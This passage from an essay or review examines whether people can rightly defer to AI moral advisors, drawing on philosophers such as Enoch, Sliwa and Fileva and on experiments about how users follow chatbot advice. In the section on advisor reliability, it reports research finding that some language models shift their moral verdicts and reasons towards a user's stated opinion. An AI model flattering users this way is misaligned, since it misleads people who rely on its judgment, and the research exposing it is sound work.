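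Crisp was answering Hallvard Lillehammer, who doubts that such reliance is always objectionable and thinks its legitimacy depends partly on contingent facts. Crisp replies that reliance is bad *pro tanto*, meaning that something always counts against it, though other considerations may outweigh it. He accepts that a virtuous person will properly rely on others' views on some morally charged occasions. His criticism therefore applies to each act of deference but may be minor. If the charity user has an hour to decide and the app is much better informed, losing one chance to exercise wisdom may hardly matter. A user who later works out the reasons exercises wisdom then, even though they did not when they decided.

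Fileva objects that a method of forming beliefs can fall short of the ideal without being inappropriate. A perfectly wise person would not rely on a gut feeling they could not explain, but other people do so all the time, and few think they need an excuse. If the charity user refused to give half simply because it felt like too much, they would also fall short of that ideal.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, whom Yang answers in *Against Moral Deference*, worry more that people might lose practical wisdom. They assume for the sake of argument that AI makes fair decisions, perhaps fairer than people's own. But like Vallor, they think that people who leave such judgments to machines will get worse at them for lack of practice.

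One example is a phone call seeking donations for the orphans of police officers. A generous person quickly considers whether the request is genuine, what they can spare, what they have already given and how this cause compares with others. Someone who weighs these badly may give nothing or bankrupt themselves. An app that did the weighing might lead to a better donation, but the donor would learn less about being generous.

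Eisikovits and Feldman apply the argument mainly to ordinary work such as hiring, lending and sentencing. They describe a judge who gave a man less than the minimum sentence for robbery with a toy gun because he had panicked after losing his job. A higher court made her impose the minimum, and she then resigned because she no longer had room to judge. Eisikovits and Feldman fear that people who stop using their judgment at work will also judge less well in private life.

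Eisikovits and Feldman acknowledge that if software decides more fairly, the people whom human misjudgments used to hurt may care very little whether officials get enough practice. They reply that people value their ability to judge as well as good outcomes, and that society should discuss the trade-off. This shows that something is lost, but not that the loss outweighs the benefit. If following the app saves more children's lives, the donor's lost practice seems minor by comparison. Yang argues that the loss is avoidable, because AI moral agents could help cultivate practical wisdom under the right accountability structure.

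On this argument, no single act of deference is wrong. A person who defers about charity but thinks hard about their family, work and friends may lose nothing. Working out the reasons after getting a recommendation provides some practice, but probably less than deciding first, because the app has already picked out which considerations matter. A user who wrote down their own answer before asking would get both the practice and the advice.

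### What people owe to their community

Fileva thinks the arguments about understanding and virtue fail because they concern only the individual. People routinely trust their own intuitions without being able to explain them. For example, philosophers have struggled to explain why sacrificing one person for five seems acceptable in some versions of the trolley problem but not in others, yet most still rely on their reactions to it. If lack of understanding were the problem with deference, it should also be a problem with trusting intuitions one can't explain.

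She proposes instead that each person has a duty to help their community find out what is right. She calls this "collective moral governance" and compares it to taking part in political life. A community does best if it can consult everyone's arguments and intuitions, so it expects people to develop their own judgment and use it. She therefore treats moral deference as "guilty until proven innocent". By contrast, a diner can let a friend calculate the tip just to save effort, because nobody thinks restaurant arithmetic needs everyone's contribution.

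She gives the example of a scholar who is reviewing a manuscript and knows that the second reviewer is a better judge of it. Copying that reviewer's verdict might make the scholar's report more accurate, but it would be inappropriate because the editor asked for two opinions and would get only one.

Widespread deference could harm a group even while it helps each member. Suppose that 101 people face a moral question with two possible answers, that each person has a 60% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person will be right far more often, but the majority will be right only 90% of the time.

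The result depends heavily on the assumptions. People who grew up in the same society often make the same moral mistakes, so their errors are not independent. If each person had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time, and the chatbot would be a great improvement. A community that knows its members share a prejudice therefore has a reason to listen to an outsider.

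Fileva acknowledges that not every society divides moral work equally. Some religious and traditional communities expect members to follow a text or an elder, and Plato thought everyone should listen to philosophers. She replies that such a society may become repressive, and that its authority may turn out to be selfish or not wise enough. She also quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his misguided employer's judgment for years and regrets that he cannot even say he made his own mistakes.

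Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that taking part well in a community's moral deliberation can require limited deference. Peter would be a worse participant if he insisted on seeing every instance of sexism for himself before accepting that it was there. Fileva can allow this because she presumes against deference but doesn't forbid it, and Peter has a good reason to defer.

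The fault she identifies lies in what people owe to others. One charity user who defers in private hardly affects anyone else's moral thinking, but millions of people deferring to the same chatbot might. So working out the reasons afterwards may not be enough. If everyone asks the chatbot for its reasons and finds them convincing, they may all understand their view but still hold the same one. To do their part, users also have to bring their own intuitions and objections to the discussion.

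### How much reflection each argument requires

Hills's argument requires the most frequent reflection. She holds that an action has moral worth only if the person grasps the reasons for it, so a user who wants all their moral choices to have this worth must think through every recommendation unless they already understand the reasons from earlier cases. But she doesn't say that everyone must try to meet this standard every time. Crisp also finds something to regret whenever a user defers, though a small benefit could outweigh it when the user is choosing which eggs to buy.

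Howell's argument requires reflection mainly on important recommendations, especially those that would give the user a new basic value. A user who has made concern for strangers part of their character can follow detailed advice about charities without much loss. Eisikovits and Feldman's argument requires people to reflect only often enough to keep the ability, but nobody knows how often that is. A user might keep it by thinking through one recommendation in five, as long as they don't choose only the easy ones.

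Fileva thinks that, by default, people should use their own judgment on every moral question, but she allows good reasons to override this. One such reason is that the stakes are high and deferring gives the best chance of being right. This complicates the suggestion that users should follow advice on small matters and think for themselves about large ones. The decision to give away half one's income deserves careful thought, but if the advisor is the better judge, the people whose lives depend on the money have the most to lose from the user's mistakes.

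## The case that a person can defer and remain a moral agent

When someone insists on making a moral decision for themselves and gets it wrong, the mistake often harms other people. Several philosophers therefore argue that a responsible moral agent will sometimes defer to someone with better judgment.

### The risk of wronging other people

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) imagines that he has to cast the deciding vote on funding a new war. When earlier wars broke out, he shared the national mood and thought them justified. A few weeks later he felt ashamed of that view, and he always came to agree with his friend Alon, who had opposed the wars from the start. They know the same facts about the new war, but Enoch thinks it is justified and Alon thinks it is wrong. Enoch concludes that he ought to vote as Alon advises.

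He argues from a duty to keep the risk of wronging others as low as possible, other things being equal. If he believes Alon is more likely to be right, voting on his own judgment exposes people to unnecessary risk. In such a case, he writes, "moral deference is not just permissible, but rather is morally required" (quoted in Covaci's 2019 doctoral thesis).

A person who defers may give up some autonomy or moral understanding. Enoch accepts that these may be valuable in themselves but denies that they could justify the extra risk to others from not deferring. He adds that moral understanding is supposed to help people treat others well, so someone who endangers others to improve their own understanding can't have much of it.

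Suppose the charity user, whose advisor recommended giving away half their income, thinks a tenth is enough. They have good reason to believe the advisor is the better judge, but they give a tenth anyway because they want the decision to be their own. On Enoch's view, they are putting their own agency above the people the money would have helped.

Enoch's argument is mainly about how it is reasonable to act on incomplete evidence, and Covaci doubts that it extends to moral beliefs. Enoch agrees with his opponents that there is something "fishy" about moral deference. In a summary headed *Moral Deference*, he traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgments. People normally respond to what makes an act wrong, such as the suffering it causes, but someone who defers may respond only to the fact that it is wrong. Hills and Howell make similar observations, but Enoch doesn't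 think these observations give anyone a reason to take risks with other people's interests.

Covaci replies that this does not refute most critics of deference, because they can agree that deferring is sometimes the right choice overall and still think there is a reason against it. Like Vallor, she worries about lost practice, so she objects only to deferring repeatedly.

Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* also accepts Enoch's point about risk, but distinguishes forming a belief by deference from sustaining it that way. Someone who learns from a friend where arctic foxes live can still rely on the friend's word twenty years later. It is more disappointing if the friend's word is still their only reason by then for believing that it would be wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. Knutzen concludes that people may defer when a decision is urgent, but should normally think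 about the question later if they can.

Enoch does not think the hope of becoming a better judge can justify a greater risk of wronging people now. But a person's later mistakes also wrong people, so the duty he describes seems to cover them too. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and their advisor 90%. Over ten decisions, a user who ignores the advisor will make about two more mistakes than one who follows it. By Enoch's standard, the practice in judging alone is worth having only if it later prevents more than two mistakes of similar gravity. It could if the user will often have to decide without the advisor.

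### Ordinary moral advice

Enoch's example involves a war and an exceptionally good adviser, while Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, starts from everyday cases. An engaged couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer parents to pay more towards the wedding. A journalist about to leave for a conflict zone wonders whether evading her family's questions would be lying. In each case, they ask a friend whose judgment they trust, and few people would object.

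If the couple only want to know whether the parents would be offended, their question is about psychology. But Sliwa points out that they could know the parents would happily pay and still wonder whether asking was fair, and then they would be relying on the friend's moral judgment.

Sliwa gives two reasons why the friend might judge better. First, the couple's view may be biased because they will save money if asking is fair, and knowing about a bias does not tell people how far to correct for it. Second, the friend may be better at recognising unfairness. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, where a doctor has to see many images before they can tell a harmless blotch from a sign of disease. Someone who grew up with several siblings may similarly have had more practice at judging what is fair.

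Hills distinguishes taking advice, in which a person weighs what they hear, from simply believing it. Sliwa thinks this distinction doesn't separate good cases of relying on advice from bad ones. A person who asked for help because they were biased may do worse if they deliberate again, since the bias can lead them to explain the advice away. But even trusting an expert about facts requires some thought. A patient whose doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache should not take it without question.

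If moral advice is ordinary, critics need to explain why their examples of deference look so bad. Sliwa offers three explanations without faulting deference itself.

- **Ignorance.** A man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. It is shocking that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask.
- **Controversy.** Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Thoughtful people disagree about this, and if she had asked a different friend, she might have come to believe the opposite. The owner of a disputed Monet could not settle its authenticity by picking one of the quarrelling experts either.
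- **Ulterior motives.** Susan asks her mother to make her hard decisions and then blames her mother when they go wrong. She wants someone to blame, and is not really asking what is right.

Hills also argues that acts based on deference lack moral worth. Sliwa answers that asking a better judge because one wants to do right itself has moral worth. The man in the suit may deserve less credit for the rescue than someone who knew what to do, but he would not deserve more if he had trusted his own poor judgment and happened to get it right. She compares him to a weak swimmer who calls a friend to jump in, and it would be odd to worry whether the swimmer gets full credit.

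Sliwa's argument is a good defence of a user who asks whether they are being unfair to a colleague. It is a much weaker defence of the charity user, because whether people must do as much good as they can is controversial. Sliwa says in a footnote that someone who became a consequentialist (a person who judges acts by their results, as utilitarians do) on another person's word would not be justified in their belief. So the charity user can rely on the advisor for what the money would achieve, but has to get that principle from somewhere else.

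Other philosophers think deference has benefits besides accuracy, and Covaci's thesis reviews their arguments. Wiland holds that trusting people whom others unfairly disbelieve, such as women reporting sexism, gives them the standing they deserve. McShane holds that relying on a close friend's moral word expresses the trust that friendship involves. Neither benefit applies easily to software, and someone who takes a quarrel to a chatbot instead of a friend may even lose a chance to express that trust. Driver's argument applies better. She regards deferring as a "coping virtue", a good quality for people to have because their own judgment is limited.

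### How much better the advisor has to be

Enoch's argument depends on how likely the advisor is to be right when it disagrees with the user. Consider a question with two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. The user is right 70% of the time, the advisor 90%, and their errors are independent. There are two ways for them to disagree:

- The advisor is right and the user is wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
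- The user is right and the advisor is wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

The user and the advisor disagree in 34 of every 100 decisions. In those 34, a user who always followed the advisor would choose correctly about 27 times (79%), while one who always overruled it would choose correctly about 7 times.

Even then, Enoch's duty to avoid wronging people can favour overruling the better judge. Suppose the advisor tells the user that they have no duty to give, and the user thinks they do. There is still a 21% chance that the user is right, so they should give if withholding a gift they owed would be more than about four times as bad as making one they didn't owe.

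The user may not know how reliable the advisor is. Suppose they think it equally likely that the advisor is right 90% of the time and that it does no better than a coin toss. Its expected reliability is then 70%, the same as the user's, so when they disagree each is equally likely to be right. The disagreement also lowers the chance that the advisor is the reliable one from 50% to about 40%, because a coin-tossing advisor would disagree with the user more often.

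The same even odds apply whenever the two are equally good judges. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that people find moral deference suspicious because it looks like deferring to someone who is no better placed to know.

If the user and the advisor have absorbed the same prejudice, they may both be wrong in 6% of cases, rather than the 3% expected if their errors were independent. If their overall success rates stay the same, the advisor is right in 86% of their disagreements, which is more than before, because it makes fewer mistakes that the user would have avoided. But their agreement is now weaker evidence that they are right, since it is more likely to be a shared mistake.

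Agreement loses much more of its value if the advisor tends to copy the user. If the advisor repeats the user's stated opinion half the time and otherwise judges independently with 90% accuracy, the user is right only 80% of the time when the two agree, compared with 95% if the advisor never copies. Users can avoid this problem by asking for advice before they reveal their own view.

| Advisor (the user is right 70% of the time) | Chance that the advisor is right when they disagree | Chance that both are right when they agree |
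|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 79% | 95% |
| Right 70% of the time, independent errors | 50% | 84% |
| Equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time | 50% | 84% |
| Right 90% of the time, both wrong together in 6% of cases | 86% | 92% |
| Copies the user half the time, otherwise right 90% | 79% | 80% |

### Whether anyone knows how reliable AI advisors are

Alon's track record is unusual because Enoch measures it against his own later, calmer judgments. Enoch has reason to trust those judgments more than his first reactions, so the record gives him some reason to trust Alon, even if, as a sceptic could say, Alon is only good at predicting what Enoch will think in a few weeks.

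Sliwa thinks people need even less. Critics such as Sarah McGrath say that nobody can check a supposed moral expert's answers without relying on their own moral judgment. Sliwa replies that people can't check each other's eyesight without relying on their own senses either. To trust an adviser on a question, a person needs reason to think that this adviser is reliable on it. They may have seen the adviser judge similar cases well, or someone they trust may have recommended the adviser.

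A user could collect evidence of this sort about a chatbot by writing down their own answer, the chatbot's answer and what they think a month later. But the chatbot's arguments may have changed their mind in the meantime, in which case their later agreement is evidence of the chatbot's influence as much as its accuracy.

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether language models' moral judgments stay the same when only irrelevant details change. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, each with one consideration for an action and one against it. In 48,000 simulated conversations, a scripted user asked one of four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro) what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two considerations,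 whether the user gave them in one message or two, and whether the user first stated an opinion. In some conversations the user also added either new information relevant to the dilemma or an irrelevant remark about the weather.

One of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored each answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of answers, its scores exactly matched human raters' scores 86% of the time, while two humans matched each other 94% of the time.

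The models ignored the irrelevant remarks and mostly responded to the relevant ones. But reversing the order of the two considerations changed their judgments in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Their judgments tended to favour whichever consideration came last, though this effect was significant only when the two came in separate user messages. Splitting the considerations across messages changed judgments in 10% to 24% of cases.

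The user's opinion had a smaller average effect. The GPT and Gemini models moved towards it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, though some shifts were as large as 1.5 points. Claude showed no significant shift. Models also changed their reasons to fit the user's view, sometimes with language that would let the user go ahead with a clear conscience. A user who checks the advice by reading the reasons might therefore not notice that the model had shifted towards their view.

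These results limit how reliable the models can be. If a question has one right answer and a model reverses its verdict when the order changes, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A model that does this in 22% of cases is wrong at least 11% of the time, averaged over the two orders, so it can be right at most 89% of the time. For a model that reverses in 13% of cases, the limit is about 93%. The 90% advisor in the calculation is therefore about as reliable as some of these models could possibly be on such questions.

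Consistency sets only an upper limit on reliability, because a model that always said no would be perfectly consistent. The researchers also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and models may be steadier on easier questions. On some of these dilemmas both answers may be defensible, so a reversal need not be a mistake. But the advice a user gets would still depend on luck, much as Eleanor's depended on which friend she asked. The charity user may get a different answer depending on whether they mention their ailing parent or the children abroad first.

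Most other tests are not designed to show how far a user should trust an advisor. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at a 2026 AI conference, reviewed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and only 33 also asked for justifications. Fifty-two compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowdworkers or experts.

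A high score on such a test may be weak evidence of reliability if the reference answers are often wrong. Suppose a model matches people's answers to two-option questions 90% of the time, and those answers are right 80% of the time. If the model is just as likely to match a wrong answer as a right one, it is right only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). When it disagrees with a user who is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model is right in about 55% of cases. That figure would be 79% if the model were right 90% of the time.

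Snoswell and colleagues have a more basic objection to reference answers, which is that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there may be no definitive answer to compare with. They want researchers to assess whether a model's reasoning is good and its verdicts are reasonable and consistent. This is sensible, but it makes Enoch's argument harder to apply to AI. Without knowing which verdicts are right, we can't tell whether the advisor is right more often than the user. His argument is then easiest to apply where people broadly agree on the answer, which is often where users least need advice.

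The survey also found that nearly all the tests give models a description in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one paper made models find those facts in raw information, and only three tested whether models ask for more information when they should. Real users leave things out, and if the charity user forgets to mention their parent, a good adviser would ask whether anyone depends on their income. A model could score well on almost all the existing tests without ever asking such a question.

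### Why high ratings are not enough

People often like chatbots' moral advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes a comparison with The Ethicist, a column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

Ratings like these show what people think of the advice, but the raters can't check it against known correct answers. They may prefer advice that is clear and kind, or that agrees with them. An advisor that always told people what they already believed might get excellent ratings, but it would be right only as often as they were, so following it would not lower their risk of wronging others.

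The ratings have some value as evidence, because people can sometimes recognise a good answer that they could not have found themselves. They would be better evidence if raters wrote down their own views first and still rated advice highly when it contradicted those views. But to show that an advisor is more reliable than its users, researchers would need some standard other than the users' approval.

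### Whether an AI system can be a moral expert

Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, argue that moral experts exist and that some AI systems could be among them. They argue that moral expertise is possible even if morality has no objective truths, because there are experts in fields such as literary criticism, where people rank judgments without settling whether objective truths exist. They add that moral philosophers can be experts despite disagreeing, as doctors and lawyers are, and that a sensible person consults more than one expert when experts disagree. They also think that choosing an expert and deciding to follow their advice can itself be an autonomous act, especially when there is no time to consider the reasons.

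On their definition, a moral expert either knows what people ought to do or can help them see what they have good moral reasons for doing. They think the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers propose would meet the second condition, because it would have access to relevant facts and arguments and could point out a vague concept or a gap in someone's reasoning. They leave open whether a machine can understand any of this, since it could help the user understand either way.

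This makes it easier for software to count as an expert, but it gives users no reason to take its word. Rodríguez-López and Rueda themselves point out that an assistant that offers no verdicts gives users nothing to defer to. They object to auxiliary advisors for leaving users too passive, and they consider uncritical deference to any AI system undesirable.

They also mention Driver's distinction between experts who reach true moral judgments more often than others, experts who act well, and experts who analyse morality with unusual insight. Someone can be one kind of expert without being the others. A chatbot that sets out the best arguments for and against giving away half one's income has some skill in analysis. But if its verdict changes when the same arguments come in a different order, it has not shown that it is an expert judge, which Enoch's argument requires. Lange likewise counts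 AI systems as authorities only when they have demonstrated their reliability.

None of this rules out deferring to AI on narrower questions. A user may know that they always side with their brother in family quarrels. If a chatbot reads both sides' messages without knowing which sibling is asking, the user might reasonably expect it to judge more fairly than they would. As in Sliwa's cases, the user would have specific reasons to distrust themselves and to think the advisor does not share the problem.

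### Who answers for the choice

Moral agency includes judging, acting and answering for what one does. Constantinescu and colleagues argue in *Blame It on the AI?* (2022) that a user who follows an AI advisor's recommendation remains responsible for the choice. If that is right, people cannot use an advisor as Susan used her mother. They choose to ask, decide how far to trust the answer and then act on it.

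Suppose the charity user follows the app's recommendation to give away half their income and can then no longer pay for their parent's care. They may still be to blame, depending partly on whether they told the app about their parent and whether they had any grounds for trusting it with a decision this large. A user who met both conditions might deserve little blame for a bad result, though they would still have to help put it right. The company that made the app may be responsible too, particularly if it advertised reliability it had never measured.

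People can also ask a user to answer for the gift in another sense, by explaining why it was right. Knutzen describes Tammy, who avoids meat because she trusts Sam's judgment. Reasonable trust in Sam may protect her from blame if he is wrong. But when someone asks her why eating meat is wrong, she can say only that Sam thinks so, which does not help the two of them work out whether he is right.

A user who has deferred is in Tammy's position until they work out the reasons themselves. They can explain why they trusted the advisor but not why they owed strangers half their income.

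## Whether people weigh AI moral advice or simply follow it

Several experiments are relevant to Lara's prediction that users of an advisor would accept its recommendations without reflecting on them. In most, people read a short moral dilemma and some advice, then said what someone in that situation should do. None of the experiments used an auxiliary advisor or asked anyone to give away half their income.

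If people weigh advice, good reasons should persuade them more than bad reasons or none. If they defer, the reasons should matter little, and they should follow an advisor they trust more readily than one they don't.

### Advice about everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three online experiments with British participants. The experiments used dilemmas that someone might really take to a chatbot. In one, a person has agreed to sell their uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 online.

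In the first experiment, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. The advice always favored the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic option for others. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants answered on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

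Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the advice supposedly came from a human or an AI made no significant difference, even though participants rated the human as more reliable (58 out of 100, against 51 for the AI). With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a difference of about ten points in either direction, so it doesn't prove that AI and human advice were equally persuasive.

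Larger studies have had similar results, however. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. Both kinds of advice had little effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about making the wrong decision were easier to influence, but how much people trusted AI made no difference.

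If people defer to advisors they trust, an AI should lose its influence after giving them useless advice. Landes and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. They asked 490 people about either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car, then had them try a chatbot called AdviceAI. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice. When one of these participants asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, this group rated the chatbot's advice −33 on average, while participants given a helpful version rated its advice 38.

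Everyone then returned to the dilemma and read sensible-sounding advice that they believed AdviceAI had written. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had used. Altruistic advice moved them towards the altruistic option by about 6 points after the helpful version and 11 after the useless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effects of the two kinds of advice were about 24 points apart after the helpful version, and earlier nonsense from AdviceAI is unlikely to have reduced this gap by more than about 5 points.

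The researchers picked these two dilemmas because advice about them had an effect in the first experiment, so advice may have a smaller effect on a typical moral question. But the comparison between the two versions of AdviceAI is still fair, and it counts against the idea that people follow moral advice because they trust the advisor. After participants read the useless version's advice about the dilemma, their average rating of its quality rose from −33 to about 1.

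Ignoring an advisor's record can be reasonable. The biologist whose colleague joked about her statistics did not need to trust him, because she could check the draft herself. Participants may likewise have judged AdviceAI's reasons on their merits, or they may have followed the advice because it sounded competent.

### Whether reasons add anything

The third experiment was designed to separate these explanations. All 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice about the dilemma. One group got the advice with the same reasons as before. A second got only a recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep the length similar. The third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

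A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this second effect and urge caution about it. Good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than no reasons.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether an AI's moral advice "seems good enough" and, if they find no sign that something has gone wrong, follow it because the AI gave it. They compare this to glancing over an AI-written email to make sure it won't backfire.

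Participants did not defer blindly, since they did not follow the squirrel-based advice, but this falls well short of the reflection that Lara or Hills has in mind. People can see that squirrels are irrelevant to the price of a laptop without thinking about what they owe an uncle. The experiment shows that people can reject the worst advice, though it does not show whether they would notice a reason that sounds sensible but is false or irrelevant, which is a mistake a modern chatbot is more likely to make.

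The finding about good reasons is also less certain than it sounds. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. With groups of about 220, that three-point gap could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the figures are compatible with good reasons adding nothing to the effect of a bare recommendation or doubling it.

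Participants didn't simply follow the AI either. Those given good reasons or no reasons started about 75 points from the selfish end of the scale and moved about 8 points towards it, which is a weight of advice of roughly 0.11. This average doesn't show whether everyone shifted slightly, as people might if they treated the advice as one more piece of evidence, or one person in nine switched completely and the rest ignored the advice.

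*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment on whether moral advice influences people more when it includes reasons. The researchers asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then approved of pushing.

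| Supposed source | Argument included | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

ChatGPT's advice had a very large effect on participants. They rated the advice as more plausible when it included an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.29 without), but they were no more likely to follow it.

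The researchers suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing and gladly take any advice as an easy way out. This may be true of the footbridge dilemma, but it explains the laptop experiment poorly, because few people agonise over $100, and giving reasons for the advice made no detectable difference there either.

Another possible explanation for both cases is that people who got only a recommendation could easily supply the reasons themselves, since anyone can see that five deaths are worse than one, or that $300 is more than $200. The charity user, by contrast, doesn't know what half their income would achieve abroad until the advisor tells them. Reasons might matter much more when they contain facts that the user lacks, but neither experiment tested this.

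A smaller study appears to contradict these results. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer because everyone before them had given it. The 165 Russian participants judged 18 dilemmas resembling the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from a group of actors posing as participants, from an AI, or from an AI that added a sentence or two of moral philosophy. The AI was actually a researcher playing recordings in a synthetic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI chose an answer that the researchers expected participants to find wrong.

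Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons influenced people more than the AI without them, and about as much as the human majority did. But their measure of conformity leaves the direction of the result in doubt. They measured the average distance between participants' answers and a set of "predicted" answers, which was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. They interpret a low score as conformity, which is correct if the predicted answers were those given by the AI and the actors in the human majority. However, the paper also says that the predicted answers came from the control group, who heard no advice. If these were the control group's own answers, a low score would mean that people had resisted the advice, and the AI without reasons would have been the most influential.

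The interviews afterwards fit the researchers' interpretation better. Several people who had heard the AI give no reasons dismissed it as soulless or badly trained, while some who had heard its reasons said the reasons made the right answer clearer.

Even if that interpretation is right, the result may be compatible with the larger studies. An AI that repeatedly recommends what most people think is wrong looks faulty, and a sentence of philosophical justification might make it look competent again. People would then stop dismissing its advice as nonsense without being persuaded by the reasons themselves.

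### Advisors who disagree or change their advice

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four further studies. One used everyday dilemmas and, unlike the experiments on laptops and footbridges, included a group who received no advice. In its statistical model, a typical participant chose the selfish option about 37% of the time without advice, 49% after selfish advice from an AI, and 31% after altruistic advice from an AI. Human advice had similar effects.

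In another of the studies, 361 people received two pieces of advice on each dilemma, one supposedly from an AI and one from a human. When the two agreed, 61% to 68% of participants chose the recommended option, depending on the dilemma. If the researchers picked that option at random, a person who ignored the advice would still match it about half the time, so only about 23% to 36% of the answers depended on the advice.

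When the two advisors disagreed, participants tended to side with whichever they rated as more helpful, and favoured neither the AI nor the human overall. They may have compared the two arguments and chosen the better one, or they may have already leaned towards one option and rated the advice for it as more helpful.

Liu, Moore and colleagues predicted that people would accept moral advice that suited them and find fault with the rest. The evidence for this is mixed. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and that of the altruistic advice at 79. Yet in the second experiment, the same selfish advice moved people further than the altruistic advice did. They may have welcomed an excuse to take the extra $100, but they had also started closer to the altruistic end, which left them more room to move the other way.

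Wolff found the opposite pattern in a study of 356 people who made a decision before receiving advice. Altruistic advice overturned selfish decisions more readily than selfish advice overturned altruistic ones. However, the two studies with AI and human advisors may not be independent, because the tables describing their participants are almost identical.

People who work with an advisor for longer might learn when to trust it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant first advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers.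 It then advised them to protect civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human had similar effects.

These cadets may not simply have followed the assistant's last recommendation. Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the second recommendation brought many of them back to their original view. Of the 30 who had changed their minds, 16 ended with exactly the answer they first gave. Because everyone received the two recommendations in the same order, the study cannot show whether the second one persuaded them or just gave them an opportunity to return to their first answer.

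Some cadets took only part of the advice. One chose an option with fewer total deaths but refused the one that killed only civilians, because it "would make me a monster". This cadet did not simply accept or reject the recommendation, but treated it as a reason to move toward the recommended option and had another reason to stop short of it. Researchers could observe this only because they offered more than two options.

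The cadets also explained their answers in writing, and in at most 8% of the explanations they wrote that they were simply following the assistant. In most, they gave moral reasons, such as saving more lives or the duty to protect civilians. If these explanations are accurate, the cadets were thinking about the question and not just obeying.

### Whether people notice the influence

People may not know why they changed their minds. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave participants advice written by ChatGPT, attributing some of it to a human, then asked them to judge either the footbridge dilemma or a version in which a switch diverts the trolley towards one person. ChatGPT had argued for both sides when the researchers reworded the question, so chance determined which advice each participant saw. Afterwards, 80% of participants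 said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

The number of participants who admitted to being influenced may have been about right. Across the whole experiment, 20% said that they would have answered differently without the advice. On the footbridge dilemma, 63% approved of pushing the stranger if ChatGPT recommended it, and 25% approved if ChatGPT advised against it. If nobody moved in the opposite direction to the advice, each recommendation changed about 19% of answers on average.

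The participants who said ChatGPT's advice had changed their answers seem not to have been the ones it swayed. Krügel and colleagues used participants' replies to work out how each said they would have answered without advice. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so these hypothetical answers should have been much the same whichever advice people had read. But they depended on the advice as much as the real answers did. Many of the people it swayed must therefore have denied it, while others probably reported a change it had not caused.

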